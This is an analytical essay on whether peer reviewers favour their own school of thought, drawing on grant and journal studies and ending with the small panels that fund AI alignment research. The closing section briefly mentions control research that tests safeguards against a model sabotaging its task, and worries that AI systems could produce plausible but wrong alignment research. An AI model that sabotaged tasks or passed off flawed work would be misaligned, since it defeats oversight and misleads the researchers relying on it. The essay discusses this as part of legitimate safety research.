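Whether reviewers knew the applicants' names does not fully explain the different results. The medical school hid the names and the NIH did not, which fits the idea that reviewers favour people they recognise. But the reviewers whom Gallo and colleagues studied also knew the names, and the experts among them were still harsher.

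Rivalry would make reviewers harsher on their own topic where they compete for the same money. One would expect more rivalry at NIH than at the medical school, because NIH panels consist of active scientists, most of whom depend on NIH grants. Rivalry therefore does not explain why the medical school's reviewers were harsher. Li's estimate for NIH is a net figure, however, so some reviewers' hostility to competitors may hide part of other reviewers' favour.

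Boudreau, who led the medical school experiment, has since reviewed 52 experiments, published up to 2025, that randomised changes to real peer review. He concludes that a review depends mainly on who the reviewer is and what they know, and that many changes to procedure alter reviewers' behaviour without changing their judgements much. He also finds that peer review is better at removing unacceptable work than at ranking good work, although funders usually have to choose among good proposals. But he calls the experiments sparse and fragmented, and none could compare the reviews with the true quality of the work.

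He adds that a reviewer's expertise, methods, standards and taste come together, and that no experiment can change one while keeping the rest the same. When the medical school assigned a close reviewer at random, it also assigned that reviewer's school of thought. Suppose half the reviewers on a topic belong to the applicant's school and add 0.5 points, while the other half belong to a rival school and take off 1.5. Reviewers on the topic will then score the proposal half a point lower on average than outsiders, even though each of them favours their own school.

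## Do reviewers favour their own school, methods and circle?

A reviewer can be strict with her own topic and still prefer her own school. Suppose Hale, the forest ecologist who distrusts simulation, reads four proposals that would each get a 6 from an impartial outsider. She takes a point off the two about forests, because she knows where forest studies go wrong, and adds 0.8 to the two experiments, because they belong to her own school.

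| | Experiment (her school) | Simulation (another school) | Average for topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests (her topic) | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Coral reefs (a distant topic) | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Average for school | 6.3 | 5.5 | |

Hale is hard on a rival who runs forest experiments, and harder on someone who wants to simulate the forest. Researchers who sorted her grades by topic would find her a point harsher on her own topic, and those who sorted them by school would find the 0.8 bonus for her own school. But if the funder had received only forest experiments and reef simulations, her averages would have been 5.8 and 6.0, and both habits would have been hard to see.

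Researchers who look for the bonus therefore need a measure of school that does more than reflect the topic. They have tried co-authorship, the type of journal a person publishes in, and reviewers' ties to a journal that promotes one approach.

### Former co-authors and strangers

*PLOS ONE*, a large online journal covering all of science and medicine, asks reviewers to judge only whether a manuscript is scientifically valid, not how important or novel it is. It has no space limit and accepts about 70 per cent of submissions. Teplitskiy and colleagues obtained its files on 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts from 2011 and 2012, with 24,022 reviews. The reviewers knew the authors' names.

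The researchers used a publications database to build a co-author network of 1.8 million people. They put a reviewer at distance 1 if he or she had ever written a paper with one of the manuscript's authors, at distance 2 if the two shared a co-author, and at distance 3 or more otherwise. They used the shortest route to any author because a reviewer may know the head of a laboratory but none of the junior staff. At the time, authors could suggest reviewers, and they had suggested more than half of those at distance 1. Authors presumably suggest people who will like their work, so the network seems to capture some kind of affinity.

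The researchers scored each recommendation as 1 for rejection, 2 for major revision, 3 for minor revision or 4 for acceptance. Across all manuscripts, first-round scores were 0.20 points higher for each step closer the reviewer was to the authors. Among reviewers of the same manuscript, the difference was only 0.09 points, or 0.11 after adjusting for the reviewer's prominence. The drop suggests that closer reviewers tended to get better manuscripts, or more conventional ones that editors could easily match with a sympathetic expert.

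Former co-authors (distance 1) scored manuscripts 0.23 points higher on average than reviewers at distance 3 or more, equivalent to 23 in every 100 of them moving up one category, such as from major to minor revision. The estimated chance of a reviewer recommending rejection rose from 7.1 per cent at distance 1 to 20.4 per cent at distance 3 or more.

### Loyalty or shared views

Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that most of this gap comes from shared views of what is valid. The journal they studied tells reviewers to ignore importance and novelty, so reviewers' taste for either should matter little. Yet its reviewers disagreed about as much as those at ordinary journals do, with a reliability of 0.19.

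The researchers argue that nepotism is not the main cause either, because a reviewer at *PLOS ONE* has little reason to cheat for a friend. Publication there is a modest reward, and accepting one manuscript does not push out another. In experiments, hiding authors' names has also had small and inconsistent effects.

Their best argument concerns reviewers at distance 2, who have little to gain from the author's success and are usually allowed to review under conflict-of-interest rules. They still scored manuscripts 0.09 points higher than reviewers at distance 3 or more. (The article prints this as 0.88, but its estimates give 0.088.) If closeness in the network reflects shared views, one would expect this kind of gradual decline in scores with distance.

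The researchers also cite a historical case in which shared experience affected a technical judgement. The quantitative evidence for continental drift was widely known among the geologists who debated it, but how far they trusted that evidence depended on which part of the world they studied.

The argument from distance 2 is suggestive at best. Two people with a co-author in common may well have met, perhaps because they had the same supervisor, and they can be friends without having written a paper together. Authors can also suggest their friendliest colleagues as reviewers, and the researchers did not adjust for who had suggested each reviewer.

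After the first round, former co-authors still scored manuscripts about 0.3 points higher than reviewers at distance 2 did, but reviewers at distance 2 no longer gave higher scores than more distant ones, and may have given slightly lower scores. This looks more like loyalty to collaborators than favouritism towards a school. But by then reviewers had seen each other's recommendations, and they may mainly have been checking whether the authors had made the changes they asked for.

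Teplitskiy and colleagues accept that nepotism surely plays some part. They had no measure of the manuscripts' true quality, so they cannot say whether reviewers close to an author were too kind or distant ones too harsh. Closeness and prominence together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation between reviewers of the same manuscript. Editors tend to avoid reviewers with close ties, so the data contain few of the pairs in which the effect should be largest. The researchers conclude that an editor often has to choose between an expert inside the author's school and one outside it.

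### Basic panels and applied engineers

Grant panels differ from journals in that one applicant's success reduces the chances of others. *Similar-to-me effects in the grant application process* draws on 7,189 EPSRC applications from 2000 to 2007, each with at least one engineer from one of 39 major British universities. Just under 30 per cent succeeded. The researchers had the names of the panel members as well as the applicants, so they could look up what both had published in the previous five years.

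They measured how applied a person's research was by the share of their papers in journals of applied technology, rather than engineering science or more basic research. They averaged this share for each team and each panel, and called panels above the median "applied" and those below it "basic".

When a basic panel judged the applications, a team that was one standard deviation more applied (with about 31 percentage points more of its papers in applied journals) had a success rate 2.4 percentage points lower, a gap equal to 8 per cent of the average success rate. With an applied panel, such a team's success rate was 0.3 points lower, which could easily be chance.

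If both kinds of panel favour their own school, the applied panels' neutrality can be explained only if something else held applied teams back with every panel. Suppose every panel lowers the more applied team's chances by p points, and each kind of panel also shifts the chances by s points towards its own kind of research. Then p + s = 2.4 and p − s = 0.3, so p is 1.35 and s is 1.05. A general handicap and an own-school preference on both sides would produce these figures exactly, but so would a bias that only basic panels have.

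The researchers avoid the word "bias" because, without data on what the teams later achieved, they could not tell which panels were judging wrongly. They reason that if the type of research has no bearing on merit, the basic panels are biased and the applied ones are not. If applied teams go on to produce less, the applied panels are too lenient.

The contrast between the two kinds of panel is uncertain. In one test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 4 per cent. But in a single model of all the applications, the difference was only 1.4 to 1.7 standard errors from zero. The label "applied" is also loose, since the median panel had published only about 13 per cent of its papers in applied journals. A comparison of more sharply divided panels might find a larger effect. Applicants could not choose a sympathetic panel, because EPSRC did not tell them in advance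 who would sit on it. But its staff chose members to suit the proposals, so basic and applied panels probably also judged different subjects.

Institutional ties made no detectable difference. In about 23 per cent of the applications, a panel member and an applicant came from the same university, and the estimated effect on the chance of success was 0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.3. The effect was even smaller when a panel member worked at the university where an applicant had taken a PhD. Teplitskiy and colleagues report that in an older Swedish competition for medical fellowships, applicants who shared an institution with a reviewer gained 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

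The researchers think the EPSRC result suggests that the council handles conflicts of interest adequately. The result also fits Travis and Collins's view that cognitive particularism matters more than old-boyism, although a shared university is a crude measure of a reviewer's circle and misses friends who work elsewhere.

Reviewers may also have favoured applicants who resembled them in ways unrelated to research, such as gender. On panels with few women, all-female teams had a success rate about 9 points lower than all-male teams, compared with 1.4 points lower on panels with more women. The evidence that the two kinds of panel differ is again weak.

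### Results for and against the reviewer's view

Neither study could vary how well a piece of work agreed with its reviewer's views while keeping everything else the same. Mahoney (1977) did this in *Publication Prejudices* by writing a fictitious article and changing its results. At the time, psychologists were arguing about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists, who relied on rewards to change behaviour, almost all denied it.

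Mahoney's article described preschool children who received toy prizes for solving puzzles. He sent it to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods, and asked them to review it for a book. He randomly assigned each reviewer one of five versions, all with the same introduction and method. Sixty-seven replied.

In one version the data favoured rewards. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels and data for two of the curves, so the results went against rewards. A third version had no results. The remaining two had ambiguous data, with a discussion section that was in favour of rewards in one and against them in the other. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 means reject, 2 major revisions, 4 minor revisions and 6 accept.

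| Version | Method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour rewards | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Results go against rewards | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous results, discussion favours rewards | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous results, discussion goes against rewards | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The method was identical, but reviewers rated it 1.8 points lower when the results went against rewards. Mahoney's article also contained an accidental mistake, an impossible division of eight children into groups of three. Of the reviewers who saw results in favour of rewards, 25 per cent pointed this out, compared with 71 per cent of those who saw results against rewards.

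The second group was right about the mistake. A reviewer can favour her own school without saying anything false, by checking unwelcome work more carefully than welcome work. An editor who read only the critical reports would find sound objections and have no reason to suspect a preference.

Reviewers did not recommend the version with results in favour of rewards more strongly than the version with no results, so the gap came from their marking down unwelcome findings. Arguing for rewards in the discussion did not help either when the data were ambiguous, although those scores were so close to 0 that a small bonus would have been hard to see. If these reviewers favoured their own school, they did so in how they treated evidence.

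The experiment was small, with only 12 people reviewing the favourable version and 14 the unfavourable one, and several of the differences between the two groups only just reached statistical significance. Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from their link to the journal, and he had no comparison group of psychologists who thought that rewards did harm. Perhaps most psychologists would have found the unfavourable result implausible. Someone who has often seen rewards work has grounds to doubt a study that finds the opposite, though that is hardly a reason to rate the same method lower.

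Later experiments borrowed the design to test for other biases. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary of a trial by Emerson, Warme and colleagues, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed versions of a clinical trial that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, gave its methods higher marks and found more errors in the negative version. This repeats Mahoney's finding about errors with many more reviewers, but it concerns a general preference for positive results. That preference cannot easily explain the gap Mahoney found, because both of his versions reported clear-cut results.

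In a more recent preregistered experiment, psychologists used dummy submissions to test whether reviewers prefer significant results. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* reports that they did, but not by a huge amount, and that earlier studies with similar designs, including ones from 1982 and 2010, had generally found larger effects. Mahoney's gap might shrink in the same way if someone repeated his experiment with several hundred reviewers from both camps.

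### What disagreement can show

Mahoney also asked his reviewers how closely they expected to agree. They predicted a reliability of 0.69 for their ratings of the method, but the actual figure was 0.03. Four decades later, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality, and the outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

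Reviewers favouring their own school could explain this disagreement, as it could the Coles' findings, but there are other possible causes. One of the researchers told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that reviewers were "internally consistent" but differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers from the same school could therefore find the same three weaknesses and give scores of 2 and 4.

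Agreement also depends on the mix of applications. Gallo and colleagues found that pairs of reviewers agreed on funding decisions for 81 to 82 per cent of poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best. If the 25 applications were mostly good, as Hamilton's title suggests, agreement would have been low.

Discussion brings the members of a panel closer to agreement with each other, but not with other panels. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides about an earlier study, Carnes and Pier (2017) report a reliability of 0.08 for individual reviewers' scores before discussion. After discussion, reliability was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, which is no better than chance. If discussion mainly corrected mistakes, panels that read the same application should have moved closer together. Each panel may instead have followed the school of thought most of its members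 shared, or whoever spoke first.

A bonus that matters a great deal to a school would also barely change a reliability figure. In the earlier example of 20 grants and a panel with seven members from school A, an own-school bonus of 0.5 moved 2.5 grants to A. The panel's average scores had a standard deviation of 0.5. If the ten reviewers' errors are independent, each reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6 (0.5 × √10) and a variance of 2.5. When the two schools submit equal numbers of proposals, the bonus adds only 0.5²/4, or about 0.06, to that variance, which is about 2 per cent of the disagreement between reviewers.

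Removing the bonus would hardly improve their agreement, but B would get its 2.5 grants back. For the same reason, it matters little that closeness explained such a small share of the variation at *PLOS ONE*.

High agreement does not rule out a preference either. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of the European Union's research fellowships and training grants, reviewers generally agreed closely, even before discussing the proposals. This may be partly because the proposals were good and the competition was strong. But Mahoney had warned that reviewers could agree perfectly if they shared methodological biases.

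To detect a school preference, researchers would have to know the school of each reviewer and applicant, which large datasets seldom record. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews they had collected from four Norwegian funders. They measured similarity between reviewers by gender and age, both of which had tiny effects. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15 per cent more than others, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. This could be because the specialists belonged to rival schools or because they held stronger opinions.

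Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers who were persistently out of line with their colleagues accounted for only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and they conclude that changing reviewers' behaviour is unlikely to help much. But that figure does not measure a preference for one school, because such a preference depends on the match between reviewer and proposal. They give the example themselves of one reviewer who is always harsher on quantitative proposals and another who is always harsher on qualitative ones. In their model, this kind of disagreement would mostly fall within the unexplained 55 per cent of variation, where it cannot be separated from chance.

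## Has this preference changed which lines of research survive?

When reviewers favour their own school, grants can move from one school to another even if the bias barely affects how much reviewers agree. Travis and Collins thought that such shifts steer science, but whether they do depends on how the losing school reacts. If its members keep applying in the same numbers, a biased panel costs them some money each year. If they change subject, or retire without successors, the school has fewer members to sit on panels and wins even less in the next round.

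### How a small preference can build up

The earlier example of two equally good schools can run for several rounds, with the own-school bonus still at 0.5 points. School A starts with 60 per cent of the panel, and after each round its share of the panel becomes the share of grants it has just won. The table shows A's percentage of the grants in two cases. In the first, each school always submits half the proposals. In the second, each school's share of the proposals also follows its share of the grants, and A starts with 60 per cent of the proposals.

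| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals stay half and half | 56 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 51 |
| Proposals follow the grants | 66 | 75 | 85 | 94 | 99 |

If proposals stay evenly split between the schools, the imbalance fades, because the bonus is too weak to reproduce the majority that caused it. A bonus above about 0.8 would make a small majority grow despite the even split. If each school's share of proposals instead follows its share of funding, school B has almost vanished after five rounds, although its work was as good as A's. Evidence for Travis and Collins's claim would therefore have to show both that one school keeps its majority among reviewers and that researchers or universities change course in response.

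### Heterodox economics in Britain

British economics seems to have both. Many heterodox economists, who reject the mainstream approach, think that economies can become unstable from within, or that theories of economic behaviour need to be based on psychology and sociology.

Britain funds university research partly through periodic national assessments, in which a panel for each subject rates departments on their recent publications. The ratings decided about 16.5 per cent of the research money in 1986 and over 90 per cent from 1992. *The UK research assessment exercise and the narrowing of UK economics* (Lee, Pham and Gu, 2012) describes who sat on the economics panels. The chair took names mainly from the Royal Economic Society, which asked a committee of heads of economics departments for nominations. Of the 30 assessors who served in the four exercises from 1992 to 2008, 28 were mainstream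 economists. If each assessor added 0.5 points to work from their own school, a panel with that balance would favour mainstream work by an average of 0.43 points.

The assessors could not read everything, but committed to examining at least half of the submissions in detail. Economists widely believed that the panel relied on the Diamond List, a 1989 list of 27 core journals, nearly all mainstream. Lee and his co-authors do not claim that the assessors just counted articles in these journals, but the correlation between a department's share of such articles and its rating was 0.88 in 2008. Believing that the list mattered, many departments told staff to aim for these journals and hired people who could publish in them. Articles in Diamond List journals rose from 18 per cent of submissions in 1992 to 39 per cent in 2008.

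In 1992, heterodox work made up 3.2 per cent of submissions to the economics panel from the 21 departments with surviving records. Its share of submissions was 2.6 per cent in 2001 and 1.0 per cent in 2008. Lee and colleagues also counted the heterodox economists in England, which had 80 per cent of the UK's research-active economics departments.

| Where heterodox economists worked | 1996–2000 | 2002–03 | 2012 |
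|---|---|---|---|
| Economics departments with a research rating | 83 | 48 | 33 |
| Economics departments without one | 47 | 58 | 45 |
| Outside economics departments | 24 | 48 | 57 |
| Total | 154 | 154 | 135 |

The number of heterodox economists in rated departments fell by 60 per cent (the article says 70), but the total fell by only 12 per cent, which suggests that heterodox economics was marginalised more than eliminated. Some of the 83 may not have changed jobs, because the number of rated departments was also falling, and economists whose departments lost their rating would have moved to a different row of the table.

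The article's percentages imply that heterodox submissions also shifted away from the economics panel, falling from about 73 in 2001 to 27 in 2008, while those to other panels, such as business, rose from about 112 to 130. The pattern continued in the 2014 assessment. According to the Post-Keynesian Economics Society, which promotes heterodox work, universities submitted 56 articles from the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*, a leading heterodox journal, but sent only four of them to the economics panel.

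A school of thought may still suffer in the long run if its members leave economics departments. In 2012, nine of the 13 top-rated departments had no heterodox economist, and these 13 taught just over half of the country's research students in economics. Current members can continue their work in business schools, but they will be hard to replace if most future economists never meet any of them.

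### Did the panels cause it?

Lee (2007), in *The Research Assessment Exercise, the state and the dominance of mainstream economics*, recalls his earlier prediction that ranking departments by Diamond List journals would leave heterodox economists with at most a token presence. By 2012, 15 of the 28 rated departments had no heterodox economists, and only seven of those had been without any throughout. The prediction was nearly right, but the same outcome would be expected under other explanations too.

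Heterodox work may have been worse on average, so that an impartial panel would also have rated it low. Lee and his co-authors have no measure of quality independent of the panel and the journals. The correlation of 0.88 fits a panel that favours mainstream journals, but also one that recognises good work, if the best work tends to appear in those journals.

The decline may also have begun before the assessments or happened without them. The headcounts start in 1996, by which time four exercises had taken place, and there is no comparison with a country that did not rate its departments. Mainstream economists already ran most departments and might have hired people like themselves anyway. In a 1994 survey, only 15 of the 42 departments outside the top group mentioned anything other than mainstream economics in the aims of their courses.

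Hiring to suit the panel is harder to class as a rival explanation, because it is part of Lee's own account. A department that expects the panel to prefer one school of thought will hire from that school, even if the expectation is wrong. The panel may then never see the work it would have marked down. Universities also choose whose work to submit, and *Measuring research excellence amongst economics lecturers in the UK* found that they entered only 54 per cent of economics lecturers in the 2014 assessment. The small number of heterodox submissions in 2008 therefore mostly reflects what departments expected of the panel, and only indirectly how the panel judged.

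Lee also had a stake in the argument. Times Higher Education's *REF 'risks narrowing economics'* notes that he called himself a heterodox economist, and his article compares what happened to heterodox economists with cultural genocide. That does not affect the counts, but Lee and his co-authors decided who was heterodox without a second opinion from a mainstream economist.

The funders did little to remove the suspicion. Before the 2014 assessment, the Association for Heterodox Economics nominated several people for the panel, and none got a place. When asked about this, an official replied that diversity on the panels would "not specifically include paradigmatic diversity". The funding does not seem to have made British economics less influential, at least by citations. *The Objective Measurement of World-Leading Research* counted 450 of the most important economics articles in each of two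 periods, and the number from Britain rose from 45 in 2001–08 to 54 in 2008–14. That increase could easily be chance, and citations are a poor guide to what the profession lost because they favour large schools.

### Italian professors and a randomly drawn commission

Italy offers a better test in one respect, because no learned society chose the judges. Since a 2010 reform, candidates for permanent professorships must first qualify in a national procedure. Corsi describes the 2012 and 2013 procedure in *Diversity and the Evaluation of Economic Research*. After applications closed, the ministry drew five commissioners for each discipline at random from full professors who had volunteered and had published enough. The commissioners received three counts for each candidate (books, articles and chapters, and articles in listed top journals) and could depart from the suggested thresholds.

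A random draw prevents anyone from packing a commission, but it reproduces the balance of the pool. If one eligible professor in ten is heterodox, a commission of five will have no heterodox member 59 per cent of the time.

D'Ippoliti's *Research Evaluation in Economic Theory and Policy Making* compares cronyism with what he calls diversity of ideas, which is nearly the comparison Travis and Collins had in mind. Among 586 candidates for associate professor, those with connections to the commission were 6.1 percentage points more likely to qualify. Controlling for candidates' topics and methods reduced the advantage to about 3 points, roughly one standard error from zero. Candidates who published in many branches of economics did worse, and so did heterodox candidates. A candidate with a fifth of their publications in heterodox economics was about 13 points less likely to qualify than one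 with none, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to 26 points.

D'Ippoliti's figures do not fully support his conclusion that connections stop mattering once one considers a candidate's ideas. The advantage from connections halved when he added the measure of how widely a candidate published, then hardly changed (from 3.0 to 2.8 points) when he added the heterodox share. The sample also shrank by 46 people at the first step. An effect of 3 points with a standard error of 2.7 is compatible both with no cronyism and with as much as he found at first.

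Lower quality remains a possible explanation here too, but a weaker one. Zacchia, Corsi and D'Ippoliti report in *Diversity of backgrounds and ideas* that economists with heterodox methods or unpopular topics were less likely to qualify for the top posts, whatever their publication figures. So the commissions were not just counting publications. They may have read the work and found it weaker, which publication figures cannot rule out, or they may have preferred their own school. Seeing how the same candidates fared before commissions with different balances of schools would help separate the two explanations, but each discipline had only one commission.

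Candidates could also withdraw after they saw the commissioners' names, and those who failed could not apply the following year, so heterodox candidates who faced an unsympathetic commission had a reason to withdraw. If the weaker ones withdrew, the penalty among those who stayed would understate the commission's preference.

Over the longer run, Zacchia finds that the work of Italian economists has drifted away from heterodox approaches and the history of economic thought. Corsi, D'Ippoliti and Lucidi had warned in *Pluralism at Risk?* that an earlier Italian assessment would push research in this direction. This drift alone doesn't show that assessment caused it, especially since economics may have been moving the same way elsewhere.

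### Proposals that cross disciplines

Economics is a single field with an unusually sharp division. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examines work that falls between fields. It uses all 18,476 proposals, successful and unsuccessful, submitted to the Australian Research Council's main scheme for basic research from 2010 to 2014. The scheme covers every discipline and funds 15 to 20 per cent of proposals.

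Applicants choose from 1,238 research codes and give the percentage of the project that each one represents. The codes form a tree, with narrow fields inside groups and groups inside broad divisions. Bromham and her co-authors borrowed a measure that biologists use for the diversity of species. It scores a proposal from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even split between fields that are as far apart as possible in the tree. With the same split, a project by biologists and artists scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists.

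The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to win. The fitted equation gives the chance of success as

log(p/(1 − p)) = −1.355 − 0.403 × distance

where p is the probability of funding and distance is the score from 0 to 1. That works out at 20.5 per cent for a proposal in a single field and 14.7 per cent for the most interdisciplinary kind. The relationship held after Bromham and colleagues allowed for the year, the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university. It appeared in most divisions, which rules out the possibility that interdisciplinary proposals merely average the success rates of strong and weak disciplines.

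An own-field preference would produce this result even if nobody disliked interdisciplinary work. Suppose reviewers add 0.5 points to a proposal entirely in their own field and 0.25 points to one that is half in it. If each proposal goes to reviewers from the fields it covers, a single-field proposal will average 0.25 points more than an equally good one split evenly between two fields. But if specialists are stricter about their own topic, as they were at the American medical school, the proposal that crosses fields should have the advantage.

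The Australian data cannot settle this because they contain no information about the reviewers. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, suggests that specialists may not know how to judge a plan for combining disciplines, which would be a lack of knowledge rather than a preference. Bromham and her co-authors add that such proposals may be less focused, or worse on average. They also did not track what happened to the rejected projects. A success rate nearly 6 percentage points lower would reduce the amount of interdisciplinary work only if researchers stopped proposing it, which the study does not test.

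### After a star scientist dies

Observational studies can seldom separate a dominant school's influence from the quality of its work. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, came closer by using the deaths of leading scientists, which usually have nothing to do with the state of the field. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

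The researchers took each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life and used an algorithm to find the articles closest to it in subject. They treated each group of articles as a subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive, matched on such things as the journal and year of the star's paper and the star's age. Before the deaths, the two sets had grown and shrunk in step.

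After the star's death, former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years, the gain had made up for the loss. NIH grants followed the same pattern. The newcomers published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent of their year, but no more in the least cited quarter.

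Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central topics, but the growth came from papers that cited no work from within it. They were close to the star in topic but distant in approach, and one would expect a difference in approach to matter if reviewers favour their own school.

The design deals well with several rival explanations. The natural rise and fall of subfields should affect both sets equally, and the result held for sudden deaths as well as expected ones. Lower quality can't easily explain why outsiders had stayed away, since their papers did so well once they arrived. However, the deaths don't show how the star had kept them out.

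The stars rarely kept outsiders away by judging their work. Only three of the 452 had served on an NIH panel in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, which fits their finding that the effect of a star's death was concentrated in the subfields of the most eminent stars. Such reluctance is self-selection by applicants, though they may be guessing accurately how the star's allies would review their work.

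Some evidence suggests that those allies play a part. Among the subfields of the more eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by about 14 per cent where few of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels. Where more of them had, it fell by 7.5 per cent, though that fall is within the margin of error. Only about a tenth of these subfields had more collaborators on panels. The researchers warn that this comparison shows only a correlation, because subfields whose members sit on panels may differ in other ways, such as how crowded or well funded they are.

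The outsiders did not publish more in total after the star's death, so the papers they added to the star's subfield replaced work they would have done in other subfields. Azoulay and his co-authors do not conclude that the stars had been harmful, since a leading figure who holds a young field to shared methods may help it progress, and the chance of controlling a field may encourage scientists to take the risk of starting one.

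## What does this predict for the small pools that review AI alignment research?

The star scientists whom Azoulay and colleagues studied seldom sat on the panels that judged their subfields. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, a dozen people or fewer can decide a round of grants, and many of them do the kind of work they judge. If reviewers favour their own school, the effect should matter more in alignment than in a large field. But none of the studies described so far included alignment reviewers, so this remains a prediction based on Travis and Collins's claim.

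### Who judges the proposals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn, publishes each panel's recommendations. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the 2025 round had twelve "recommenders", six on a Main Track and three each on tracks concerned with freedom and fairness. Nine let the fund publish their names.

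Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant that shows how much another dollar would be worth as the grant grows. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how far he wants to rely on each of them. The recommenders do not vote or agree on grades. Instead, an algorithm lets them take turns directing money to whatever their own curves rank highest (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They can change their curves after talking to each other, and in 2025 Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

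This gave people unequal influence. The three people on the Freedom Track directed $14.0 million of the $34.3 million, or about $4.7 million each. The average per person was $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. A simulated recommender, which averaged the curves of all twelve people, directed the remaining $3.6 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned panels of the same sizes for 2026, but they received about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), written by one of the recommenders, describes the workload. The fund budgeted 30 hours per person, including one hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. The work took far longer than 30 hours, yet this recommender read no application in full, and panel members often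 relied on AI summaries. An organiser replied that recommenders only had to form opinions on 50 applications and had divided up the closer reading.

Oliver Habryka, who helped build SFF's software, opened a similar system to other funders in 2026. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, says that he picks the evaluators unless a funder brings its own. Each evaluator submits a ranking, and funders choose whose rankings to follow. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct. They also get AI tools, which have no vote. He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million.

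Part of that money comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017 and is now closing. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), it relied largely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. In 2019 its members voted independently and then discussed their votes (*Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*, 2019). The fund grew quickly, and between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. By then it often assigned similar proposals to the same manager (*Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, 2023). Its successor uses full-time staff instead. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) announces a head of fund and one programme officer, whom the fund was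 still hiring.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also relies on staff. According to Longterm Wiki (2026), a machine-compiled reference site, the funder's 2025 call for technical safety proposals was for about $40 million across 21 research areas. MATS, a programme that trains early-career researchers under mentors, offers fellows a place with Jake Mendel, one of the funder's programme officers (*Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*). They investigate grants with him, process incoming proposals and interview outside experts. If mentors elsewhere in MATS choose their own fellows, each is in effect a one-person review panel.

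The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the largest public competition, the Alignment Project. Its partners included other governments, charities and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers judged short expressions of interest on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with an AISI "research sponsor". A panel independent of the sponsors judged the revised proposals, and each partner could also score them by its own criteria. AISI does not say how many people sat on the panel.

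UK AISI reports that it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one application in eight passed the first stage and about six in ten of those passed the second, so most of the selection happened in the early screening, for which the published timetable allowed one week. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

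### What alignment researchers disagree about

AISI's guidance sets out two research questions. The first is how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, which researchers call control. The second is how to design systems that do not try. Some researchers approach the second question through interpretability, examining a trained model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. Others work on mathematical theory, such as agent foundations, the study of what it means for any system to have goals and reason about the world.

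These groups disagree about what counts as progress. Control researchers test whether their safeguards would catch a model that was trying to sabotage its task. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth, a theorist whose research SFF supported that year, argues that the greater danger is that early systems will produce alignment research that looks right but is wrong, and that people will rely on it. If he is correct, a successful control experiment does little for the main problem. Control researchers would count the same experiment as progress because it brings them closer to getting useful work out of systems that nobody can yet trust.

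In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reviewed a series of other researchers' plans, including interpretability, and argued that most did not address the difficulty he considers central. In 2025 Soares was one of the six Main Track recommenders at SFF.

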